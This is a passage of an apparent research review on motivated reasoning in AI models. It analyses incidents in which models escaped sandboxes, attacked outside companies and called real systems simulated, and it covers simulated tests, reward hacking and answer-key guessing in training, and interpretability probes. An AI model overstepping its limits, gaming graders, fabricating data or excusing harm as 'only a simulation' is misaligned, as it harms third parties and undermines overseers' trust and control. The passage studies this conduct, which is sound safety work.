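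Anthropic and AISI disagree most clearly about why newer Anthropic models behaved better. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have helped. AISI replies that it cannot tell whether the models were better aligned or better at recognising an alignment test. In the wider evaluation, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Opus 5.5 never attacked in replays of the incident itself, and AISI thinks this may be partly because the model suspected a test.

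Both explanations can be true, but better alignment should protect people even when a model thinks it is doing ordinary work, whereas recognising a test should not. Comparing only the runs in which a model shows no suspicion would help separate the two, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Anthropic's replays of its own incidents contain records of the real internet, so they offer fewer signs of an artificial test. In these replays, Mythos 5.1 was consistently more cautious than the models involved in the incidents. Opus 5 was not, since it always held back on the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never did on the research model's. This unevenness suggests that the problem has not been fixed across all situations.

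### OpenAI's incident and outside review

OpenAI disclosed its Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls it the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test and breaking into another company. It attributes the attack to an attempt to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

That purpose is consistent with a drive to finish, or at least to score well, but it does not establish motivated reasoning. The models might have misread their limits, understood the limits and ignored them, or never thought about them. Only the models' reasoning could help separate these possibilities. OpenAI's technical report reconstructs what the agents did and explains why the safeguards failed, but it quotes almost none of their reasoning. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood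 Research, an AI safety group, published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts. This access matters because all the figures for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's own experiments.

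Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier METR document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which is separate from that investigation. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

### How often this happens

Anthropic's four incidents comprise seven runs. After finding the fourth, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. A rate of seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, would mean very little because most of those runs presumably had no open connection and no blocked task, and so gave the model no occasion to make the same mistake. A useful rate would include only runs in which a model could reach outsiders and had a reason to try.

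The UK test comes closer to this. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its 43 runs, a sample small enough that the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of 35 runs. The other five models had no recorded unsanctioned actions, but they averaged only about nine runs each, and a model that oversteps in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of nine clean runs. All of these figures come from tests with the filters off and, in some cases, with no legitimate solution. They count unsanctioned actions, which a model can take with or without biased reasoning.

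Incident lists can also exaggerate a model's bias toward finishing its task, because they leave out mistakes that have no victim. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes about whether a system is off limits. In 50 cases it attacks a stranger's system, and in the other 50 it abandons a legitimate target. The model has no bias toward finishing, but only the first 50 mistakes can produce a victim and a report. Someone who read the reports would conclude that the model always errs in favour of its task.

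If the early Opus 4.6's first attempt to quit had worked, the run would have ended as an abandoned exercise, and nobody would have listed it among the incidents. Developers could correct for such omissions by searching their transcripts for tasks that models wrongly gave up, as well as for attacks, and comparing the two counts in settings where both mistakes were possible.

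## Simulated tests and counts from training runs

Four incidents can't show how common biased reasoning is, or whether newer models are less prone to it. So Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents that it could run many times on different models. It also searched its training records for milder forms of the same reasoning.

### An exercise with no permitted solution

The main simulation is a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. A second AI model, the auditor, simulates a realistic internet and its users and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

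These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because the auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear authorisation. The wide gap between Mythos 5 and the other two models is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

In every harmful run, Mythos 5 had called something in the setting fake. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it took the computer systems to be real but described the people or accounts it met as bots or actors. It never did severe harm after writing that both were real.

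This pattern could come from an honest reasoner that attacks only when it believes nobody can be hurt, or from a motivated one that calls the setting fake because that would justify the attack. To separate them, an experimenter could add a permitted solution to the same simulated internet and count how often the model still called the setting fake. If the share stayed about the same, the model would be either good at spotting simulations or too ready to see them. If it fell sharply, the usefulness of the conclusion would be affecting how often the model reached it. Anthropic suspects biased reasoning in these runs but did not repeat the detailed follow-up experiments it had performed on the incidents.

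### When the model is right

The models were correct that the environment was simulated. An AI model had written the messages from the supposed people, and if the messages read as AI-written, it was reasonable to infer that bots had sent them. In the 24% of harmful runs where Mythos 5 believed that the systems were real but the people were not, its only factual mistake was about the systems.

Deliberately crashing a flight simulator endangers nobody, and it is worrying only if the pilot cannot reliably tell the simulator from an aircraft. That concern applies to Mythos 5, which had already called the real internet a simulation. A model that writes "simulated" in both tests and real settings has not detected the difference between them, even when the label is correct.

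Replays of the incident transcripts avoid this problem, because the internet in them was real. Anthropic stopped the transcripts just before a harmful step and asked various models whether the systems were real. Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that they were real about 65% of the time on the Mythos 5 transcript and 79% of the time on the internal research model's transcript. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so between 0% and 22% of the time.

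Just after the step, Anthropic also asked the models whether the reasoning had been biased. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 nearly always said it had, while Mythos 5 said so about 23% of the time on its own transcript. The newer models had the easier task of criticising another model's work, but when Mythos 5 also judged another model's work, the research model's transcript, it acknowledged bias only about 37% of the time.

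In the simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that they were in a simulation less often than Mythos 5 did, and even when they reached that conclusion, they took severely harmful actions less often. The second improvement is more reassuring because it could protect people when a model mistakes a real situation for a simulation. In Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave, Anthropic calls it prudent for a model that suspects a test "to behave as if the consequences may be real". Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

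Newer models may also recognise tests without writing it down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety report Anthropic published with that model. An AI investigator reviewed transcripts from a broad audit of the model's behaviour, using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

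cheema complains that Anthropic does not estimate whether this awareness makes behaviour better or worse. It could do either in a simulated attack. A model might hold back because someone is grading it, or go ahead because there is nobody to harm. AISI's doubt about why newer models behaved better therefore applies to these simulations too.

### Tests outside security exercises

Anthropic gave the same models ordinary tasks in software engineering, data engineering, machine learning and system administration. The models could not complete these tasks without probing or breaking the simulated boundary of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they worked. The table combines these results with those of the security exercise and a separate score for biased reasoning, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

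| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in ordinary work | Median score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | about 5–7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 5 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | – |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 1 |

Overstepping is not confined to security work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but in Anthropic's own results Sonnet 4.6 tried more often. Attempts became much rarer in later models. Severe harm in the security exercise did not decline in the same way. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused it somewhat more often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, perhaps because they are more capable, and Mythos 5 stands out from all of them.

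The sandbox results are counts of actions, so they do not show whether a model misjudged what it was permitted to do or ignored the boundary. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking learned in training explains most of the differences between models.

A business test gives a clearer example of reasoning that changed with the task. Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards, rationalised taking part in price-fixing when it was useful in the test, although it had previously described the practice as unethical. This resembles the difference between judging an action out of context and judging it during a task. But it is only one example, and a model can also give inconsistent answers for reasons unrelated to usefulness.

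Anthropic's third simulation was based on parts of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. None of the eight models in the table attacked the simulated company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to hack rewards attacked it in 38% of runs.

Mythos 5 never attacked here, which is surprising given what it did in the other security exercise. One difference is that this prompt included a statement that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count as a solution. Such an attack could not finish the task, so a bias toward finishing was unlikely to produce reasoning in favor of it. But the statement may also have worked simply because it was clear. An experimenter could test these two explanations by forbidding the attack in one version of the prompt and, in another, saying only that it would earn no credit.

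### How Anthropic scored biased reasoning

The score in the last column comes from 12 scenarios Anthropic wrote, which had drawn biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other released models. In some, the model could publish a malicious package or attack computers outside the permitted network. Each model went through every scenario five times, for 60 runs per model, and another model graded the reasoning from 1 to 10. Severe cases included the argument that publishing a package to a registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry".

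Models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 had medians of about 5 to 7. The latest models tested, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, had medians of 1 and means of about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic concludes that its training has progressively reduced the bias, but the medians did not fall steadily. Mythos Preview had a median of 1 and a mean of 2.4, and the median rose to 4 in Mythos 5, which came after it.

The choice of scenarios favours the newer models, because a test built from one model's failures would make a second model look better even if both were equally prone to biased reasoning, but in different situations. The change within a single training run is stronger evidence. On the same 12 scenarios, Opus 5 had a median of 5 early in its reinforcement learning and 1 by the middle. Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning during that training, so it is unlikely to have tuned the model to this test.

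Like the judge in Howe and Carroll's experiment, the grader could also confuse bad conduct with bad reasoning. Anthropic writes that the grades seemed well calibrated when people reviewed individual transcripts, but doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed with the grader.

Grading is especially difficult here because the scenarios were simulated. The grader marks a model down for explaining away evidence that its target is real, even though the target isn't real. This can still be fair if the model argues badly. In one of Anthropic's examples, Mythos 5 claims that a date in 2026 shows the environment is staged, which is a bad argument for a true conclusion. But a model that noticed a real flaw in the simulation would deserve a better grade, so the grader has to assess the argument separately from the conclusion.

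In these tests, models with more biased reasoning did not always do more harm. Opus 4.6 was among the worst for biased reasoning but did severe harm in only 21% of runs of the security exercise. Mythos 5 scored somewhat better on bias but did so four times as often. The scenarios differed, and an older model may reason just as badly but lack the skill or persistence to carry out an attack. A more capable model could therefore do more damage even if its reasoning is slightly less biased.

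### What the system cards add

Anthropic now also scores motivated reasoning in its general audit, which covers about 4,100 sessions per model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 showed less motivated reasoning than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, and about as much as Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than Mythos 5 to take dangerous actions once someone had convinced it that it was in a simulation.

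The measures also conflict for Sonnet 5, which showed more motivated reasoning in the audit than Opus 5 but did severe harm less than half as often in the simulated security exercise.

The system card defines motivated reasoning as reaching conclusions that are convenient for the task and that "shift if the task is different". This is close to the reversal test, but a judge model scores each session separately, and the method doesn't require a session to include the same evidence with a different task. The judge therefore usually has to guess whether the conclusion would have shifted.

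The judge was Mythos 5, the model with the worst record of accepting bad arguments about simulations. If it also accepted them from other models, it would have scored every model too leniently, especially those that argued as it did. That would make the improvement from Mythos 5 to its successors look smaller, so it does not explain the improvement. The audit also scores every session for motivated reasoning, whatever the session is about, so the average is useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often motivated reasoning occurs. Anthropic lists impossible tasks among the gaps in the audit's coverage and says the audit needs more scenarios with them.

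Despite progress on this measure, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when its instructions called for them, including that the moon landing was faked. It recognised in its reasoning that the claims were false, and went along partly because it judged them to be "low-harm". It may have reached that judgement because it allowed the model to follow its instructions.

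The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews its sections on impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and publishing harmful content to public package registries. All three appeared in the summer's incidents or their replications, so Anthropic seems to have made them part of its regular testing.

The best evidence for comparing developers comes from AISI. Järviniemi and colleagues found the problems particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but got similar results from other companies' models, so the problems are not unique to Anthropic's training. The 12-scenario score covers only Claude models, so it cannot show whether other developers' models have also improved.

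### Excuses in the training records

Reinforcement learning produces far more transcripts than any test. Anthropic used a classifier, a model instructed to sort text, to find episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. The classifier flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes across five models and three stages of training. Anthropic considers these cases mild, and none was nearly as severe as the Mythos 5 incident.

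| Form of reasoning in Mythos 5's training | Share of flagged episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "The tests won't check this" | 42.1% | Restarting a program by force breaks the instructions, but the grader looks only at the final file |
| Excuse to give up | 18.6% | The model calls a task infeasible, reconsiders, then declares it impossible |
| Guessing the answer key | 15.5% | The model settles on 7 but answers 6, because the key probably has 6 |
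| Finding a loophole | 12.7% | A shortcut is within the letter of the rules, so it must be acceptable |
| Explaining away failures | 10.5% | The model cannot find out why a test fails and dismisses the failure as unrelated |
| "This isn't real" | 0.5% | The model invents card details because the environment is simulated |

Two other forms, excusing a broken rule afterwards and arguing away a safety concern, made up about 0.1% each.

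About two thirds of the flagged episodes involve a conclusion that helps the model finish the task. Excuses to give up, such as wrongly declaring a task impossible, are the second most common form. These conclusions are convenient but don't complete the work. Some tasks may accept "impossible" as an answer, which would make giving up a quicker way to finish. Otherwise, these episodes suggest a broader bias toward whatever ends the episode with the least trouble.

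Guessing the answer key is a different fault. The model still believes the answer is 7 but reports 6 to satisfy a grader. This is closer to reward hacking, or to sycophancy toward the grader, than to a distorted reading of evidence.

Under the theories discussed earlier, training should correct false beliefs about detection more readily than false beliefs about permission. The large share for "the tests won't check this" need not contradict that prediction, because the classifier counts correct arguments as well as mistaken ones. Anthropic notes that biased reasoning often occurred where the environment did not properly enforce a constraint, so the models may often have been right about the tests. The fault lies in inferring that an action is permitted because nobody will check it.

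The main excuse in the Mythos 5 incident, that the environment was simulated, was rare in training. A separate scan found that Mythos 5 used it to defend reckless, dishonest or destructive actions in about 0.025% of its training episodes. Most of these were computer-use tasks in which flaws had made the intended solution unavailable. The model fabricated data, guessed large numbers of passwords and reset other accounts. In one case, it decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that this was a sandbox anyway.

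The websites in those tasks were simulated, so a model could have learned from accurate evidence to expect simulations. Learning that recklessness is acceptable in a simulation is separate, and more dangerous if the model mistakes a real website for a simulated one.

In certain computer-use tasks, the excuse fell from 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. The late rate for Opus 5 was higher, at 0.21%, yet Opus 5 behaved much better than Mythos 5 in the simulated security exercise. The rate of this excuse at the end of training therefore predicts later behaviour poorly.

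### Why the rates did not rise

During reinforcement learning, the rate of flagged episodes fell from 4.1% to 2.1% for Mythos Preview and from 3.4% to 2.0% for Mythos 5, and stayed at roughly 2.5–3% for the other three models. If reward strengthened convenient reasoning, the rate should have risen. Anthropic concludes that its environments do not directly encourage the bias. Howe and Carroll found a steady rise, but they had rewarded the conflicting behaviour in every training example.

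The incentive argument predicts that motivated reasoning will increase only where breaking a rule earns a reward, and Anthropic tries to keep rule-breaking from being rewarded. On a large group of coding environments, its classifier flagged rewarded cheating, meaning obtaining answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials, in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes and 0.12% to 0.44% of earlier models' episodes. Attempts were far more common, occurring in roughly 20–28% of episodes on a set of environments that recent models shared. If most attempts earn no reward, training has little chance to reinforce the excuses that precede them.

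An overall rate can also hide a rise in the environments that matter. Suppose 5% of environments leave a rule unenforced, and the rate of biased reasoning in them triples from 10% to 30%. If it falls from 2.6% to 1.6% in the other 95%, the overall rate stays at about 3%:

early: 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2.6% = 2.97%

late: 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1.6% = 3.02%

Anthropic's totals combine environments of both kinds. A much better test of the incentive argument would separate the episodes in which the convenient conclusion earned a reward from those in which it did not.

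Comparisons between models are also unreliable because each model trained on a different mix of environments. A model whose mix had more unenforced rules would have more chances to produce excuses. Anthropic warns against direct comparisons for this reason. It is also unsure how closely the mild cases are related to the severe one.

The classifier could miss a growing problem because it flags a model only if the model shows that it has recognised a constraint. If training taught the model to stop mentioning rules before it broke them, the count would fall while the behaviour stayed the same. In the coding experiments described earlier, models often left their cheating out of their reasoning. False alarms also matter more when biased reasoning is rare. If 2% of episodes contain it and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, nearly a third of the flagged episodes will be false alarms even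 if the classifier finds every true case.

The flat and falling rates are still evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which any reward for finishing tasks steadily biases reasoning toward finishing them. The rates fit better if models already have the habit when reinforcement learning begins, as the imitation account predicts, and reward then strengthens it in some places and weakens it in others. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

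Anthropic mainly suspects flawed training environments. In April 2026, before it discovered any of the incidents, it froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks. It later deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments where models could cheat. That model strongly pursued high scores and attacked simulated outside systems to get them.

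This supports the idea that bad environments make models reckless, but it is weaker evidence about biased reasoning. A model pursuing a high score can attack a target it has correctly identified as off limits. Scoring the same model on the 12 scenarios before and after training on those environments would show whether the training also changed how it interprets evidence.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

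Anthropic also trains models on tasks it has deliberately made impossible. It adds a legitimate obstacle to an existing task and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

The earlier payoff example shows why this might work. Finishing earned 10 points, a detected violation lost 20, and an agent that broke the rule finished 90% of the time. On a task with no permitted solution, stopping would normally earn nothing, so breaking the rule gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of detection is below 45%. If stopping earns 8 points, that chance must be below 5%. Awarding points for stopping therefore removes most of the value of the convenient conclusion without improving the monitor.

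Mythos 5 had little of this training. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, the first with a few early environments of this kind. The second left them out, and its rewards also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now thinks leaving out the environments was a mistake.

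A comparison of two versions from a shared starting point supports that view. Midway through reinforcement learning, the model had a median score of 6 for biased reasoning and a mean of 5.2. A copy that continued with a wider range of alignment environments reached a median of 2 and a mean of 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 reached a median of 4 and a mean of 4.1. Since the released version improved too, the extra environments can account for the gap between the medians of 4 and 2, but not for the whole fall from 6 to 2.

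This is the best evidence that developers can reduce the bias, because the two versions share most of their history, but it is only one comparison on 12 scenarios. The penalty for clarifying questions may also have contributed to the difference, if the other copy trained without it. A model that has learned not to ask whether a system is in scope has to assume an answer, and it may assume a convenient one, as Opus 4.7 did.

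Rewarding a model for stopping could create the opposite bias, by teaching it to exaggerate obstacles and declare tasks impossible. Excuses to give up were already the second most common form of motivated reasoning in Mythos 5's training. Anthropic had left the early environments out partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazier. After further experiments, it no longer believes they were particularly responsible.

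The scoring scenarios also resemble the training. Many of them tempt the model to exceed its limits to finish a task, and a model that has learned to stop at an obstacle never has to justify continuing. A low score may therefore mean that the model has learned when to stop, but still reads evidence no more fairly than before. An experimenter could test this by giving the model mixed evidence about whether an obstacle is real and varying whether "blocked" or "not blocked" earns the reward. If the model's reading of the evidence favored the rewarded answer in both cases, the training would have changed which conclusion was convenient without removing the bias.

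## Evidence from inside the model

A model's reasoning trace and actions don't always show what determined a conclusion, so some researchers examine the model's computation directly. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model computes its next word from the information in these activations, but people need tools to interpret them.

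### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers record activations from many examples whose labels they already know, such as "followed the hint" and "ignored the hint". The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the probe's weights until examples with one label score high and examples with the other score low. The researchers then test the probe on new examples. They often report AUC, the chance that a random example with the first label scores higher than a random example with the second. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect probe reaches 100%.

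A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information. A person's accent can reveal where they grew up without affecting what they decide.

### Detecting answers that depend on a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to detect when a hint had changed a model's answer. They used the hint design described earlier on three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The multiple-choice questions came from four datasets covering general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. Each question appeared once without a hint and once with a hint for each option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a tag marking an option as correct.

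Suppose a model answers A without a hint. The case is "motivated" if a hint for B makes it switch to B, "resistant" if it stays with A despite a hint for B, and "aligned" if the hint favours A and it still answers A. "Motivated" here means only that the answer depended on the hint, not that the model had a task to finish.

The supposed earlier answer caused the most switches, and the tag caused the fewest. Models switched least often on algebra and most often on common-sense questions.

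For the expert and tag hints, the researchers removed every trace that contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so the probes could not succeed by detecting an open admission. They trained the probes on up to 3,200 questions per dataset and tested them on up to 800 others. Most of their results come from a Recursive Feature Machine, a probe that compares each new activation with the labelled ones. It finds which differences between activations most affect its predictions, gives them more weight, and repeats this ten times. It usually did better than a linear probe.

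The researchers compared the probes with a monitor, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano, which read the prompt, the whole trace and the answer. The probes and the monitor had to separate motivated cases from aligned ones, which is difficult because the final answer matches the hint in both kinds of case. Probes applied at the end of the trace beat the monitor for all three models, though by a smaller margin for Llama. Probes applied before the model began writing did about as well as the monitor. In one case, Qwen switched from A to B after seeing a tag and never mentioned the tag. The monitor missed the tag's influence, but the probe gave the case a score of 0.954.

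The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on many labelled cases with the same model, dataset and kind of hint, while the monitor had only a description of the hint.

The probes may also have detected whether the hint was wrong, rather than motivated reasoning. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly without a hint, and is equally likely to follow right and wrong hints. The hint would then be right in 80% of aligned cases but wrong in 93% of motivated cases, because in motivated cases the model has usually abandoned a correct answer. A probe that detected only whether the hinted option was wrong would reach an AUC of about 87%. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that models may process correct and misleading hints differently. Testing the probes only on wrong hints would remove this shortcut.

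### What an early prediction implies

A harder test used the probes to distinguish motivated cases from all others, including resistant ones, before the trace began. Detecting a wrong hint is much less useful here because wrong hints are also common in resistant cases. The probes reached AUCs of 65–82%.

Conclusion-first reasoning would explain this result. If the model selects the hinted option while reading the prompt and then writes an argument for it, the choice should be detectable in its activations before the argument begins. But the probes may have detected only that the model was easy to sway, which could be true before it had chosen an answer.

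The result is harder to interpret because Mirtaheri and Belkin had the models always choose the most likely next token, so a given prompt always led to the same trace and answer. A perfect prediction would then be possible in principle even if the model worked out its answer in the last sentence. The result is still informative because a fairly simple probe could make a useful prediction, though far from a perfect one.

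Researchers could learn more by sampling many responses to each hinted prompt. If the answer is fixed before the model writes its reasoning, nearly every trace should end with that answer, whatever the argument. If the hint only makes an answer more likely, the final answer should depend on what the model writes along the way. In Duszenko's resampling experiments, single sentences sharply changed the chance of a correct answer, which suggests that the answer is at least sometimes not fixed in advance.

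Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had favoured. In Qwen's middle layers, on general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, the probes were 99% accurate at the start of the trace. Midway through, accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The hint was still in the prompt, where the model could refer back to it, so the low point does not mean that the model had lost the information. But the pattern does not fit a model that simply chooses an option at the start and keeps it equally prominent throughout the argument.

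A 2025 workshop paper, *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, had found similar signals in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same general-knowledge questions. Its probes could predict early in the trace whether the model would follow a hint, and could detect at the end whether the answer had depended on it. The later study made the prediction before the first word of the trace and tested more models and kinds of question.

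### Turning activations into words

Researchers can create thousands of labelled quiz answers but have no comparably large set of labelled attacks on real companies, so Anthropic studied its incidents with two tools that do not require examples labelled as motivated or honest.

The first is a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in a few paragraphs of ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original:

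error = average of ‖original activation − rebuilt activation‖²

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor should do worse. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model, because without this step the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The finished autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

However, the training rewards descriptions for helping the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. A description can mention the wrong Korean king and still help, because it conveys that the text is about Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false details, or confabulations, were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several tokens. The researchers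 could check only claims about the text, because nobody can check a claim about what the model was thinking in the same way.

The researchers found indirect evidence that some descriptions of activations capture something the model uses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of one activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit to a planned rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

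The second tool, the template lens, scores single words. It averages the activations that precede a word in a large collection of text, then measures how closely a new activation resembles that average. If the new activation resembles those that usually come before "perhaps", then "perhaps" gets a high score, even if the model writes something else. The score is simpler than a paragraph but doesn't show what the "perhaps" would have been about.

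### What the tools found in the incidents

Anthropic used the tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 and the internal research model had not written down, and for signs that the models were making up excuses.

| What the researchers looked for | How often they found it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Words of uncertainty while Mythos 5 called its setting simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
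| "This is real" in descriptions of activations while Mythos 5 called its setting simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| Rationalization when Mythos 5 answered that its actions were harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
| Rationalization when the research model said it would not attack a real target, but continued | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped |

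The difference in uncertainty words is small. Even in the control, 8.2% of positions had elevated scores, so about 70% of the rate found in the passages about a simulation could be ordinary background. The lens also cannot show what the model was uncertain about. Mythos 5 might have doubted that the internet was simulated, or that its next command would work.

The 44 actions look more striking. In one, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, but according to the verbalizer's description of its activation, a real Stripe page had loaded. The word "real" did not appear in the model's nearby text, so the verbalizer was not simply repeating it. But a person testing a practice website might also say "a real page loaded" to mean that the page was not an error message. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it might also have added the word because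 of what it learned about Stripe in training.

Anthropic could estimate how much of the 19% comes from such causes by running the autoencoder on a true simulation with pages that look the same. If "real" appeared at 19% of actions there too, the signal would reflect how the pages looked rather than a hidden doubt. Mythos 5 may also have had doubts at the 81% of actions without a signal. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a test in which models could resort to blackmail, the autoencoder sometimes detected no awareness of being tested right beside a passage where the model had written that it suspected a test.

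Anthropic generated five descriptions of each token's activation in the answers to follow-up questions. It counted an answer only if, in at least three of the five sets, the descriptions of ten or more tokens showed signs of rationalization. This makes a stray confabulation less likely to count. One description, "building a justification for continuing", sounds like a direct observation of motivated reasoning.

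Anthropic offers a more innocent reading. The model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated and would probably have carried on afterwards, so "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe that text. The comparison with the research model does not rule this out, because an answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing, so the phrase would not describe it. The comparison may also have been too small. The research model produced 225 answers stating that it would not attack a real target, but it held back in only 15 of them. If those 15 were the comparison, a 5% rate would produce fewer than one signal on average.

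The tools gave a consistent rationalization signal at only one point in the research model's original run. The model had established that its internet access was real, but argued that it could still take over someone's exposed cloud infrastructure. It wrote that careful, limited use was defensible because the alternative was failing to find the hidden data. A reader could recognize that as a convenient argument without any tool. Elsewhere in the run, the tools found no sign that the model was withholding doubts or secretly believed its surroundings were real. This fits the behavioural tests, which suggested that the research model was more sincere than Mythos 5 in concluding that it was in a simulation.

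Anthropic regards the results as weak evidence. It trusts reasoning traces and follow-up answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It gives the tools more weight when they agree, but here they measured different things. A word expressing uncertainty can confirm a description of a page as real only if both appear at the same point and concern the same question.

### Did the model believe either?

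Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. People usually credit someone with a belief when the person's words and actions are consistent. Mythos 5's often were not. It wrote that the internet was simulated, but some descriptions of its activations referred to things as real, and realistic clues had little effect on its actions.

A "real" signal does not establish that a model believes something, because a model has to represent a possibility in order to reject it, just as someone who hears a noise at night may imagine a burglar before deciding it was the cat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a model's true belief "unobservable" and check only whether their measurements change when the belief probably should. For example, a more realistic test should make a model less suspicious that it is being tested, and in their experiments the signals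 of suspicion generally fell or stayed the same.

A workable standard is that a belief should help determine what the model does. The research model's written conclusion meets this standard fairly well, since the model stopped every time its reasoning began by stating that the situation was real. Mythos 5's conclusion that it was in a simulation meets it less well, because the model often acted the same way after acknowledging that its target might be real. Its unwritten signals might also have had no influence. Researchers could test this by strengthening the "real" signal, as they did with the change from "reward" to "penalty", and counting how often Mythos 5 then stopped. A comparable change unrelated to reality would show whether any disturbance had the same effect.

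Beliefs also come in degrees. A reasoner that is 90% sure of being in a simulation may write "simulated" and still have doubts, and its activations could reflect both without contradiction. The fault would then be that it wrote with more confidence than it had. But the 19% of actions with a "real" signal does not mean that Mythos 5 gave a 19% probability to being on the real internet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly warn that their own measurements are useful for comparing situations but not for estimating how strongly a model believes something.

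Mythos 5 probably did not hold either view the way a person holds a firm belief. It had information supporting both, and the idea of a simulation influenced its writing more reliably than its actions.

### The objection to the language of intent

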